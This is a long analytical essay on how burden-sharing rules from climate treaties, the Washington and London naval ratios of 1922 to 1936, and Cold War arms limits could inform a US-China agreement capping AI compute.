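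Under *ability to pay*, countries split the costs in proportion to GDP, so a country with a quarter of the world's GDP pays a quarter. The argument is that a rich country can spare the money more easily. In a stronger version, poor countries owe nothing until their income per person reaches some fraction of the rich countries' level.

*Historical responsibility* also divides the costs, in proportion to what each country has emitted since, say, 1860. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the countries that industrialised first caused much of today's warming. One objection is that most of the people who caused the early emissions are dead, and few of them could have known about the harm.

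*Common but differentiated responsibilities* is a phrase from the 1992 United Nations climate convention. It means that all countries have a duty to act, but richer ones must do more and act sooner. This lets rich and poor countries join the same treaty with different duties. The principle doesn't determine exactly how much each country must do, which probably helped governments agree on it.

The choice of dates can reverse a rule's effect. Lange and colleagues projected what each rule would cost the main parties in 2020. For the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, paying in proportion to current emissions was among the most expensive rules, but counting emissions since 1860 made it the second cheapest.

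### Contraction and convergence

Aubrey Meyer's Global Commons Institute, a small group in London, proposed a way to combine two of these rules in the 1990s. Under *contraction and convergence*, governments first agree on a world total that shrinks every year. They then agree on a date by which every country's share of that total will match its share of the world's population. Until then, shares move gradually from the first basis to the second. In the simplest version, a country's share after t years is

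(1 − t/T) × its present share of emissions + (t/T) × its share of population

where T is the number of years until convergence.

Suppose a rich country has 25% of emissions and 5% of the people, a poor country has 5% of emissions and 20% of the people, and their shares of emissions converge to their shares of population over 40 years. After 20 years, the rich country's share of emissions is 15% and the poor country's is 12.5%. If the world total has halved from 100 units to 50 by then, the rich country's allowance has fallen from 25 units to 7.5, while the poor country's has grown from 5 to 6.25.

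Under the formula, governments argue about the date of convergence instead of the shares. If the world total stayed constant, the rich country would get an average of 15% of it over the 40 years, or 10% if convergence came after 20 years. A government that accepts equal shares in principle can therefore recover much of what it gave up by asking for a late date. Negotiators could make compute limits converge gradually in a similar way.

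### What governments agreed

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted limits on their average yearly emissions for 2008 to 2012. Each country's limit was a percentage change from its own 1990 emissions: −8% for the European Union, −7% for the United States, −6% for Japan, 0% for Russia, +8% for Australia and +10% for Iceland. Developing countries, including China, had no limits.

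According to *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021), the developed countries each chose their own number, rather than deriving it from a formula, after they failed to find a set of caps that suited each one's circumstances and that they could all accept. Some countries later withdrew, others missed their targets, and a planned successor never took effect.

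The Kyoto Protocol largely grandfathered emissions, although its targets look highly differentiated. It based each country's allowance on its 1990 emissions, adjusted by up to 10% in either direction. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as Soviet industry collapsed, so a target of no change from 1990 left it with a large surplus to sell. An AI freeze based on compute at some past date could produce similar windfalls.

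In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The senators opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind developed countries without also setting new, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

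The resolution called for commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions, not for equal numbers, so a Chinese promise to slow the growth of its emissions might have met the condition. The senators would not accept a treaty that bound the United States but not China. Beijing has reportedly made a similar demand, that AI rules be equally effective against American companies.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped trying to divide a total among themselves and let each country set its own target. Each country must submit a new and more ambitious target every five years, but the treaty doesn't oblige the country to meet it. Nearly every government joined, but the pledges together are much too small to meet the agreed goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United States has withdrawn twice, both times under President Trump.

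### Too many reasonable formulas

Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, explain why unequal countries struggle to agree on a formula. If all countries were identical, every sensible rule would give the same result, whether it required equal cuts, equal levels, or equal emissions per person or per dollar of GDP. No country could argue for a lighter burden without making the same case for all the others. When countries differ, these rules give different results. Emissions per person varied between countries by a factor of more than 100 when Parson and Zeckhauser wrote, so some governments had a great deal to gain or lose from whether limits were based on present levels or on population.

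Negotiators still need a rule, because haggling over each country's number separately takes too long. The one recent example of such haggling that Parson and Zeckhauser could find was a European directive on emissions from large power plants, which took five years of twice-weekly meetings. A rule also limits special pleading. Japan could ask for a higher carbon limit because it already used energy efficiently, Canada because it was large and cold, and the United States because it defended other countries. Governments can still make such arguments under a shared rule, but they have to ask openly for an exception.

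An odd number can be acceptable if a simple rule produces it. Parson and Zeckhauser point out that countries might accept emissions cuts in the ratio of 1 to 1.32 to 1.73 if the ratio followed from a rule such as cutting in proportion to national income. Nobody would agree to those figures if someone proposed them directly. Similarly, a compute limit of 2.3 to 1 has little appeal as a number, but it could result from an agreement about what to measure.

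In practice, governments usually chose equal percentage cuts. More than 70 countries ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production of gases that damage the ozone layer, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate these gases. Twenty-one countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and eight countries around the North Sea agreed to cut pollution by dioxins and heavy metals by 70%. The few exceptions mostly put industrial and developing countries in separate groups, or favoured one party through a rule that appeared general. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let a country add a new factory's output to its baseline if the factory met four conditions, but only one factory, in the Soviet Union, met them.

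This record seems to support a freeze or equal percentage cuts for AI, but Parson and Zeckhauser give two reasons for caution. One is that equal percentage cuts can penalize restraint. In their model of two countries, more of the damage falls within the larger country's borders, so it cuts more before any treaty exists. An equal percentage cut from that point would require further sacrifice from the country that has already done more. A freeze would similarly penalize an AI leader that had slowed its own building before the talks.

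The other reason is that countries may accept a crude rule when little depends on it, but they look more closely at how the burden is shared when the sacrifice is large. Parson and Zeckhauser thought that equal percentage cuts would probably be infeasible for climate change, where the gloomiest estimates put the cost of deep cuts near 10% of some countries' national incomes. They were right about Kyoto, at least in that its members did not all accept the same percentage. A limit on AI would presumably matter at least as much to the United States and China as a limit on sulphur did to the countries that signed it.

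When a group is split between two principles, one side can sometimes break the deadlock by winning over members with no strong preference. This is harder when only two countries matter. Compromise is also awkward, because a halfway figure lacks the simplicity that made each principle attractive. Contraction and convergence partly avoids this problem by starting from one recognisable rule and ending at another, though the shares in between are as arbitrary as any other compromise.

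### Fairness and self-interest

Lange and colleagues tested whether governments back the fairness rules that cost them least. In 2004 they invited about 1,500 people involved in climate policy to say which rules the European Union, the United States, Russia and the Group of 77 with China each supported, and 230 took part. They also used an energy model to estimate what each rule would cost each party, assuming world emissions in 2020 were cut to 15% below their expected level.

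Cost and perceived support matched most closely for the European Union. Paying in proportion to current emissions was its cheapest rule, and 78% of respondents thought the EU strongly supported it. Ability to pay followed at 56%, equal percentage cuts at 51% and equal emissions per person at 40%, so the rules ranked in order from cheapest to most expensive. Across the four rules, higher costs went with significantly less perceived support from the European Union, Russia and the United States. There was no such link for the Group of 77 and China, perhaps because that bloc includes both fast-growing economies and some of the world's poorest countries.

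The American result fit the pattern less well. Ability to pay was the cheapest rule for the United States in the projections, because they assumed rapid growth in developing countries, but only 30% of respondents thought it had strong American support, compared with 61% for equal percentage cuts. Governments may have been considering their costs at the time instead of those projected for 2020. The survey also measured what people in the field believed about each party's position, which may differ from the position itself, and only about 4% of respondents lived in the United States.

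Respondents from outside a bloc were more likely than its members to see self-interest in its position. Among respondents from the European Union, 97% said self-interest played an important part in the position of the Group of 77 and China, compared with 75% of respondents from that bloc. For the European Union's position, the figures were 71% among respondents from the Group of 77 and China and 52% among those from the European Union.

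A fairness argument can affect the outcome of a negotiation even if it is self-serving. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, adds fairness rules to Nash's theory of bargaining. Each rule shifts the division towards the shares it recommends, and rules with more support have a stronger effect. Suppose two equally strong sides would otherwise split the gain from an agreement 50:50. If one side wins support for a rule that entitles it to 90%, and the rule has a weight of 1 in the model's units, that side's share rises to about 63%. If the other side then establishes an opposite rule with the same weight, the split returns to 50:50.

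When many countries negotiate, a government can sometimes gain by backing a rule that gives it a smaller share, as long as the rule hurts its strongest rivals more. When only two negotiate, the model implies that each should always promote the rules that give it a larger share. The United States and China would therefore each have reason to keep arguing for a principle that favours them, if only to offset the other's.

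Ordinary citizens show the same bias. For *A Fair Share* (2010), Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues asked 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities in late 2009 to choose between rules for sharing the cost of a 60% cut in world emissions. Each option included a cost to the respondent's household, which let the researchers estimate how much people would pay to get one rule instead of another. The dollar figures in the table are yearly amounts, adjusted for price differences and measured against the average of the four rules.

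| Costs in proportion to | Cost share of the US and similar countries | Value to American households | Cost share of China and similar countries | Value to Chinese households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | +$22 | 40% | −$154 |
| Income | 47% | +$9 | 29% | +$90 |
| Emissions above an equal amount per person | 55% | −$22 | 38% | −$78 |
| Historical emissions | 67% | −$9 | 18% | +$141 |

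Chinese respondents ranked the rules exactly by their cost to China, with the cheapest first. Americans ranked them by their cost to the United States, except that they put equal emissions per person last, below the more expensive historical rule. Americans with a university degree favoured the cheapest rule more strongly than those without one. The Chinese respondents cared far more about which rule was chosen. They would pay about $300 a year to move from their least to their most preferred rule, roughly three times what they would pay for the emissions cut itself, while the Americans would pay about $44 for the same move. Both groups put ability to pay second, which Carlsson and colleagues took as a faint sign that a compromise was possible.

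These rankings could reflect real differences between American and Chinese ideas of fairness. In *Behind the veil of ignorance*, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) tested this possibility by hiding the countries' names from some participants. They asked 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing to divide an economic sacrifice between a rich party that was growing slowly and a poorer one that was growing fast. Some students read that the parties were the United States and China and that the problem was climate change. Others read about Country A and Country B, which had to build a dam, or about two neighbouring farmers. The economic figures were the same in all three versions.

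| Average burden on the poorer party | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Two farmers | 37.9% | 34.8% |

The American and Chinese students were more than 15 percentage points apart when they knew which countries were involved, but agreed almost perfectly when they read about Country A and Country B. Kriss and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen American student and a randomly chosen Chinese student would give answers that required no further concession from either. The figure was 27% with the countries named and about 48% with them disguised, close to the 50% expected if the two groups had identical views.

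However, the disguise removed historical context as well as national loyalty. A Chinese student who read about climate change could think of two centuries of Western emissions, which have no counterpart in a story about a dam, so some of the gap may come from relevant history that favours one side. Even so, the American students moved too, from 42% to 34%, and the gap in the named version was larger among Americans who described themselves as very patriotic. Negotiators of AI limits can't forget which country they represent, but they could ask neutral outsiders to judge a disguised version of the problem before the talks.

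### One commitment for everyone

Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argue that climate negotiators should agree on a single minimum price for carbon emissions instead of dividing up quotas. A price can be the same everywhere, while quotas differ by country and each government can press for years for a larger one. A government that asks for a higher price must accept that price itself, and one that seeks a lower price to reduce its own burden also reduces everyone else's effort. The four summarise the bargain as "I will if you will." Each country would collect its own carbon tax and keep the revenue.

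Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the principle in a laboratory. Groups of four people could put money into a common project that benefited all of them, although each did better individually by contributing nothing. The players had different amounts of money and got different benefits from the project. For 212 of the players, the experimenters enforced the agreements. Each group negotiated under one of three procedures:

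- Individual commitments: each player decided how much to promise, as governments do under Paris.
- A complex common commitment: the players had to agree unanimously on a separate contribution for each of them, as governments tried to do at Kyoto.
- A uniform common commitment: each player proposed one minimum contribution for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part.

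| When the experimenters enforced agreements | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who joined the negotiations | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment, as a share of the best possible level | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average contribution, as a share of the best possible level | 45% | 48% | 83% |

The complex procedure failed mainly because only 43% of its negotiations ended in agreement. When players did agree, they committed to 87% of the best possible level, almost as much as under the uniform rule. The uniform procedure always produced an agreement because the lowest proposal took effect automatically. Players could also safely propose a high minimum, since nobody would have to contribute more than the others had accepted. The uniform rule did best even when the experimenters did not enforce promises, though it gained the most from enforcement.

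Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, later ran an experiment in a more realistic setting. At six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland, 120 students represented ten countries or blocs. At each conference, one committee negotiated a common goal and separate national pledges, while another negotiated a uniform carbon price. The price committees cut emissions by an average of about 20% between 2030 and 2050, compared with 5% in the pledge committees. The carbon price also had more support, with 93% of delegates voting for it and 80% for the pledges. Because there were only six conferences, the difference in emissions was statistically clear only for 2050.

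Poorer countries can object to a uniform price because they did less to cause climate change and their people can less easily afford more expensive fuel. Cramton and colleagues reply that rich countries should use a "green fund" to pay poorer ones for adopting the price. At the simulated conferences, the students representing India and South Africa, and sometimes China, raised this objection. Hofmann and colleagues report that these students joined because they expected their countries to suffer most from climate change and hoped to win money from a green fund at a later conference.

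That hope points to a weakness in the experiment. The organisers had told delegates not to discuss payments, so the price committees could agree on one number while postponing the question of who would pay whom. A real green fund would need its own formula for contributions, and governments could then argue about income, population and history again. The organisers had also told the price committees that governments had already agreed to a uniform price, so only its level was left to negotiate.

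The uniform price also left countries' shares of emissions almost unchanged. In the students' conversion table, a price of $120 cut every participating country's emissions by 40% and a price of $180 cut them by 80%, so a single price had the same effect as equal percentage cuts. These experiments give some support to negotiating one number for everybody, but they don't favour an equal ceiling over an equal-percentage rule, because the experimenters chose what would be uniform before the talks began.

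The theoretical case for a uniform rule is also weaker with only two parties. Schmidt and Ockenfels predict an efficient result under the uniform rule if at least three of the four players take part. With fewer, a player may not gain enough from the others' matching contributions to justify its own. The United States and China would be only two participants, but together they do most of the world's frontier AI development, so their position may be closer to that of all four players than to that of two out of four.

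### The same rules applied to compute

Suppose a treaty reduces the total in the 90:10 example from 100 units to 80. The United States has about 340 million people and China about 1.4 billion. In 2025 their GDPs were about $31 trillion and $20 trillion at market exchange rates. China's GDP was roughly $41 trillion when adjusted for its lower prices.

| Rule | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Leader's share |
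|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering or equal percentage cuts | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Equal limits per person | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Equal limits per dollar of GDP, market rates | 49 | 31 | 61% |
| Equal limits per dollar of GDP, adjusted for prices | 34 | 46 | 43% |
| Ability to pay: the cut of 20 is shared by GDP, market rates | 78 | 2 | 97% |
| Historical responsibility: the leader makes the whole cut | 70 | 10 | 88% |
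| Differentiated responsibilities: the follower is exempt | 70 | none | depends on the follower's growth |

Ability to pay, which the public in both countries ranked second for climate change, gives the most unequal result. China has 39% of the two countries' combined GDP but 10% of their compute, so dividing the cut by GDP would take away almost all of China's compute. With GDP adjusted for prices, China would have to cut more than the 10 units it has. The principle would make more sense for sharing the cost of inspections, because the countries could pay it in money.

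Rules that divide a burden start from what each side already has, so they can do little for a side that starts with very little. Even if historical responsibility required the leader to make the entire cut, the leader would keep seven times as much compute as China. To reach parity this way, the leader would have to cut from 90 units to 10.

In the race model, where a race carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, both sides would accept any division that gave the leader between 53% and 87%. Dividing the total by GDP at market rates is the only rule in the table with a fixed share in that range. It gives 61:39, which is close to 5 to 3. Equal limits per person would give 20:80, which the leader would accept only if it put the risk at about 78% or more. An American government is therefore unlikely to agree to that split, and it would serve China mainly as an opening demand.

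Chinese diplomats have not usually asked for shares by population. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold other countries back. Taken literally, equal rights regardless of size fit the same ceiling for every country better than equal limits per person, but the initiative sets no quantities. A right to catch up could also satisfy the principle, even though a country that is behind might never manage to use it.

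Developing countries in general have asked for access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors. Their request resembles the older claim of a right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986 with the United States casting the only vote against. China's own claim to special treatment is weaker than it was at Kyoto. Its AI models are only months behind the American ones, and in September 2025 it said it would no longer seek developing-country benefits in new World Trade Organization negotiations.

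Some of the moral arguments from climate negotiations apply poorly to AI. The case for historical responsibility rests on past emissions of carbon dioxide that remain in the atmosphere and still cause damage. Past AI training has given the leader better models and more experience, but most of the harm a treaty would aim to prevent hasn't happened yet. The argument for equal shares per person seems stronger for running AI services than for training frontier systems. Doctors, teachers and companies in a more populous country need more of these services, but a finished model can serve a billion people as well as a million if there are enough chips to run it.

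Money can also settle a climate dispute more easily than a dispute over AI limits. Lange and colleagues assume that countries can trade emission allowances, so a fairness rule determines who pays whom but not where emissions are cut. An American company that buys a Chinese emission allowance gives China money and keeps its factory open, and neither government becomes militarily weaker. A government that sold compute allowances to its main rival would give up some of its future power. Access to medical or commercial AI services might compensate a follower for a low limit, but the follower would then depend on the leader to keep providing them.

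A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, and a government mostly cares about total emissions. With AI, each government also cares about who has the compute. A government that would exempt its rival from a climate target if global emissions still fell might reject a safer AI agreement because it left the rival stronger.

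## Ratios based on existing strength: naval limits from 1922 to 1936

A government that worries about a rival's strength may still accept the smaller share if it expects to do worse without a deal. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build large new battleships. In 1922 they agreed instead to limit their biggest warships in the ratio 5:5:3, with Japan taking the smallest share. Japan's navy had insisted on 7 tons of warship for every 10 American tons, but the treaty allowed it 6. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and then asked for the same limit as the other two countries.

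### Stopping where they stood

On November 12, 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington. The United States was then building 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). John Maurer writes in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994) that most informed observers expected a deal that would let the Americans finish them. Hughes offered to scrap all 15, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. He also proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships that the three countries would give up, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

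In the speech, published in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Hughes argued that nobody could regulate a race while it went on, because each new ship gave a rival a reason to build another. He said the only solution was "to end it now", with each navy's existing strength as the guide to its limit. Stopping immediately is the kind of conspicuous stopping point that Schelling later described.

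| | Hughes's proposed limit (tons) | Treaty limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 |
| France | left for later | 175,000 |
| Italy | left for later | 175,000 |

The treaty figures, which HistoryCentral reproduces, cover only capital ships. They set the size each fleet could have once new ships had replaced the old ones, so Britain and the United States would not reach exact parity until 1942.

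"Existing strength" depended on how ships were counted. Hughes gave unfinished ships partial credit based on how much work had been done on them, which helped the United States. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation argued that the real ratio was 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. By that count, Hughes's principle would have given Japan the 70% it wanted. But Hughes had proposed his ratio first, and delegates measured every other proposal against it.

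The surprise also left countries little time to build more ships before the count. Hughes proposed that they could finish any smaller warship they had begun by November 11, the day before his speech.

Britain had the most to lose from parity with the United States, since it had far more ships. But many were becoming obsolete, and 1914-1918-online points out that the Royal Navy could have ended up third in a race against the United States and Japan. The 5:5 part of the formula set an equal ceiling for Britain and the United States. Britain had the strongest navy but accepted the ceiling because it expected to lose its lead anyway.

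### Why Japan took 60%

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength since 1907. It assumed that an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan, where a defender with 70% of the attacker's strength could win. American planners made much the same calculation, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60%. Under the final limits, the difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

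On paper, Japan would have done much better by racing. According to an estimate given by the historian Thomas Buckley, also in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, the ratio in 1928 would have been 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan if all three countries had finished their building programmes.

But Japan couldn't afford its programme. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had designed it, told a parliamentary subcommittee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". Kato led the delegation to Washington and ignored a navy committee that called 70% an absolute requirement. The historian Sadao Asada, drawing partly on a confidential message Kato sent on the day of Hughes's speech, writes that Kato decided at once that Japan had to accept.

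The American fallback was also weaker than it looked, because Congress might well have refused to pay for the unfinished ships. Buckley credits Hughes with turning this weakness into an asset by trading away ships that the United States might never have completed. Harding also hoped that Congress would be more willing to pay for a race if Britain or Japan turned down a generous offer, so the proposal could improve the American fallback even if it failed.

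Hughes also had the advantage that a secret American bureau, run by the codebreaker Herbert Yardley, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. On December 2 it decoded a November 28 telegram from Tokyo that allowed the Japanese delegation to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Japan agreed to the ratio about a week later, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history from the US National Security Agency. Hughes knew from the telegram that he need not settle for 65%. The codebreaking can't explain why Tokyo was willing to go down to 60%, because Tokyo made that decision before anyone in Washington read the telegram.

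Kato Tomosaburo cared more about American bases in Guam and the Philippines than about the last few points of the ratio. In return for accepting 60%, he secured a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, though the United States could still develop Hawaii and Britain could develop Singapore. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, the United States would struggle to use its larger fleet against Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* points out that Hughes gave up little, because he believed that Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime.

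Japan also kept the Mutsu, a powerful new battleship that it had hurried to finish and that Hughes had wanted scrapped. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* explained at the time that the United States completed two more ships, the Colorado and the West Virginia, to preserve the ratio. Britain also got permission to build two, so Japan's relative position did not improve.

The cost of a race best explains why Japan signed, and the telegram and the ban on fortifications help explain why it accepted 60%. Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, still objected. He believed that a sovereign country was entitled to parity and that 70% was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted, a witness saw him in tears, shouting, "We'll get our revenge over this, by God!"

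### Cruisers, Geneva and London

Hughes had wanted the same 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France prevented this. It was offended at being offered a third of the American limit in capital ships, and accepted that limit only if its smaller ships remained unlimited. France was building too few battleships to hold out for a better ratio, but it could still refuse a treaty that also limited smaller ships.

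Britain and Japan soon began building many cruisers, while the United States built few. In 1927 President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to extend the ratio to the smaller ships. British officials had accepted equality in battleships, but said their empire's long sea routes required 50 to 70 cruisers. The Americans insisted on parity at a much lower number, since they would have to pay to build up to it. The conference ended without a treaty.

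Japan's dispute with the United States was less visible, but it mattered more for the future of the ratio. The Japanese delegates proposed using existing fleets plus authorised construction as the baseline, which would have given Japan slightly more than 70% of the American limit. This was close to Hughes's method of 1921, but it now favoured Japan. The Americans still wanted 60%, defending the agreed ratio as a precedent even though the relative strengths behind it had changed. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese informally that the United States would get that ratio by racing if it had to.

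Japanese and British delegates then drafted a compromise of 65% for cruisers and destroyers, with equal limits on submarines. The naval authorities in Tokyo ordered their delegates to withdraw it.

In London in 1930, the three countries finally agreed on limits for the smaller ships. Japan got 60% in heavy cruisers, but the United States promised to delay building three of its own, which would keep Japan above 70% in practice until 1936. Across all the smaller classes, Japan got just under 70%.

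| Conference | Ships | Japan's share of the American limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | 60% | Agreed |
| Geneva, 1927 | Cruisers and destroyers | 65% | Tokyo rejected the draft |
| London, 1930 | Heavy cruisers | 60% on paper | Agreed |
| London, 1930 | All smaller warships together | Just under 70% | Agreed |
| London, 1930 | Submarines | 100% | Agreed |
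| London, 1935–36 | Whole fleet | 100% | Britain and the United States refused |

The Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted these terms over the objections of the Naval General Staff. That July, the navy told the emperor it opposed keeping the treaty beyond 1936. In November an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who later died.

Buckley blames the Americans for part of the decline. In 1922 Hughes had combined the ratio with political agreements on the Pacific and China, but later American delegations treated 5:5:3 as almost sacred and offered no new political settlement to support it. In 1928 a Japanese navy committee argued that Japan had accepted 60% in battleships only in return for the ban on fortifications, and so had never given up its claim to 70% in other ships. In 1930 some American senators argued instead that the ban should lapse if Japan got more than 60% in any type of ship.

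### Japan demands a common limit

By 1934 the officers who had defended the treaties were losing control of the Japanese navy. Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933, forced many of them into early retirement. On December 29, 1934 (Wikipedia, *Treaty Faction*), Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

When a second London conference opened in December 1935, Japan asked for a common upper limit, meaning one maximum tonnage for all three navies. It wanted a low limit and deep cuts in the ships best suited to attack. The United States and Britain had other oceans to guard, so equal totals would have left Japan much stronger than either of them in the western Pacific. They refused, and the Japanese delegation left on January 15, 1936. The remaining powers agreed to limit the size of ships and guns, but dropped the ratios.

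In June 1935 Britain signed a much more unequal agreement with Germany, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with a higher share for submarines. Germany welcomed the terms because they allowed it to build for years. The Treaty of Versailles had left it with a handful of old battleships and no submarines. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before Germany's surface fleet had reached the limit.

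### Wounded status or new ambitions?

Japan may have left because its leaders would no longer accept a treaty that marked their country as inferior. Oh (2025) summarises research by Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee, who argue that a racial hierarchy among states can push a rising power to challenge the international order. Such a hierarchy may strengthen domestic demands for an aggressive foreign policy, or convince the rising power that the rules are closed and unfair.

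Japanese officers did talk in these terms. In 1921 Kato Kanji called the ratio an "unequal treaty", the Japanese term for the agreements that Western powers had imposed on Japan in the nineteenth century. In February 1930, as head of the Naval General Staff, he wrote that the issue was no longer naval power as such but national prestige.

Still, for most of the period the Japanese navy asked for 70%, a figure from its war plans. Japan's reaction to the 1930 submarine limit is even harder to explain by status. Japan got the same limit as the United States, 52,700 tons, but its naval planners were furious because they had wanted 78,000 tons of submarines to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific.

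Resentment alone also can't explain the timing, because it was already strong in 1921. In 1928 the navy committee still judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous", since it limited two countries that could outbuild Japan. Then the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. The Spectator's *The Voice of the Generals* (1934) described an army document that cited the defence of Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, as a reason to triple the air force. A government that expected American opposition to its expansion in China had more use for a large fleet than it had in 1922.

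Domestic politics also mattered. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) examines relations between civilians and the military to explain why Japan's government adopted the navy's risky demands. The navy also helped to create the public anger over the ratio, so that anger is not independent evidence. *Return to great power competition* traces a publicity campaign that began after the Washington Conference and in which the navy spoke increasingly openly from 1933.

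Buckley writes that at the last conference the British were willing to abandon ratios altogether, which would have removed the formal mark of Japan's inferiority. Japan left anyway. But the Americans still opposed any increase in Japanese strength beyond the old proportions, so Japan could reasonably have seen the offer as keeping it in the same inferior position without a formal ratio.

Japan's changed aims and the changed balance of power in Tokyo explain the timing of Japan's exit better than status does. Status helps explain why Japan demanded equality in 1935 instead of the 70% its planners had long wanted, and why moderate officials found the ratio so hard to defend at home. Both causes influenced the same people. The national defence policy of 1923, which reflected Kato Kanji's views, predicted war with the United States over both economic rivalry in China and discrimination against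 Japanese immigrants.

### From battleships to chips

The Washington ratio lasted as long as it did because capital ships were easy to count, Hughes fixed the baseline before anyone could do much to change it, Japan expected to lose an expensive race, and the United States could compensate Japan with something other than ships. AI compute only partly meets these conditions.

Compute would be harder to count than warships. Hughes's plan would have left the three main navies with 50 capital ships in total, each of which took years to build. Analysts already disagree widely about the American lead in compute, and the two governments would also have to agree on how to compare different chips. They would argue over chips on order and data centres under construction, as governments argued over unfinished ships in 1921.

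A baseline for AI would also go out of date faster than the naval one. The treaty was based on a battleship life of 20 years, so a count made in 1921 was still a fair guide to the fleets several years later. AI chips become obsolete much sooner, and both countries are adding new ones quickly. Within two years, a ratio fixed today could look as outdated as the American demand for 60% in cruisers did by 1927.

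It is unclear whether China expects to lose a race. It is much further behind in chips than in models, and no senior Chinese official appears to have made an admission like Kato Tomosaburo's. Japan in 1921 was also in a postwar recession, which made the cost of competing hard to ignore.

Compensation may be the most promising part of the precedent. The United States would need to offer something that China values and Washington can easily give up. Chips are an awkward choice, because selling them to China would change the ratio China was being asked to accept. Lower tariffs or limits on some military deployments would avoid that problem, though nothing the two governments have made public suggests such a trade.

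Geography helped Japan in a way it wouldn't help China. A fleet loses strength as it moves away from its bases, so 60% of the American tonnage could be enough to defend Japanese waters. A data centre in Texas can serve users or run research for a laboratory almost anywhere, so a follower gets no comparable advantage from operating near its own territory.

The size of the gap also matters. Hughes asked Japan to accept 60%, ten points less than its navy thought it needed. A freeze at today's levels would hold China to about 11% of American compute. A 5:3 ratio would be closer to the Anglo-German agreement, since China could grow several times over before reaching its limit. China might accept that more easily than Japan accepted 60%, because for some years the ratio would restrict only the United States. The German case also suggests that a follower with room to grow may leave the agreement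 before reaching its limit.

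## Equal ceilings for unequal forces: nuclear and conventional arms

In 1935 Japan asked for the same naval limit as its rivals, and they refused. Equal limits were more successful during the Cold War. The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze unequal numbers, but most later ones set the same limits for both. Neither side had to give up much to accept equal nuclear limits, because the two arsenals were already close in size. The Soviet bloc resisted equal limits on tanks and guns in Europe for about 15 years, because they required it to make large cuts.

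### SALT I: an unequal freeze

In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze each side's long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. The limits below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

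| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, at signing | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, if new ones replaced older launchers | 710 | 950 |

Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in 1974, gave the totals in his memoir as 2,360 missiles for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States (quoted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*). The Soviet Union could therefore have 38% more missiles.

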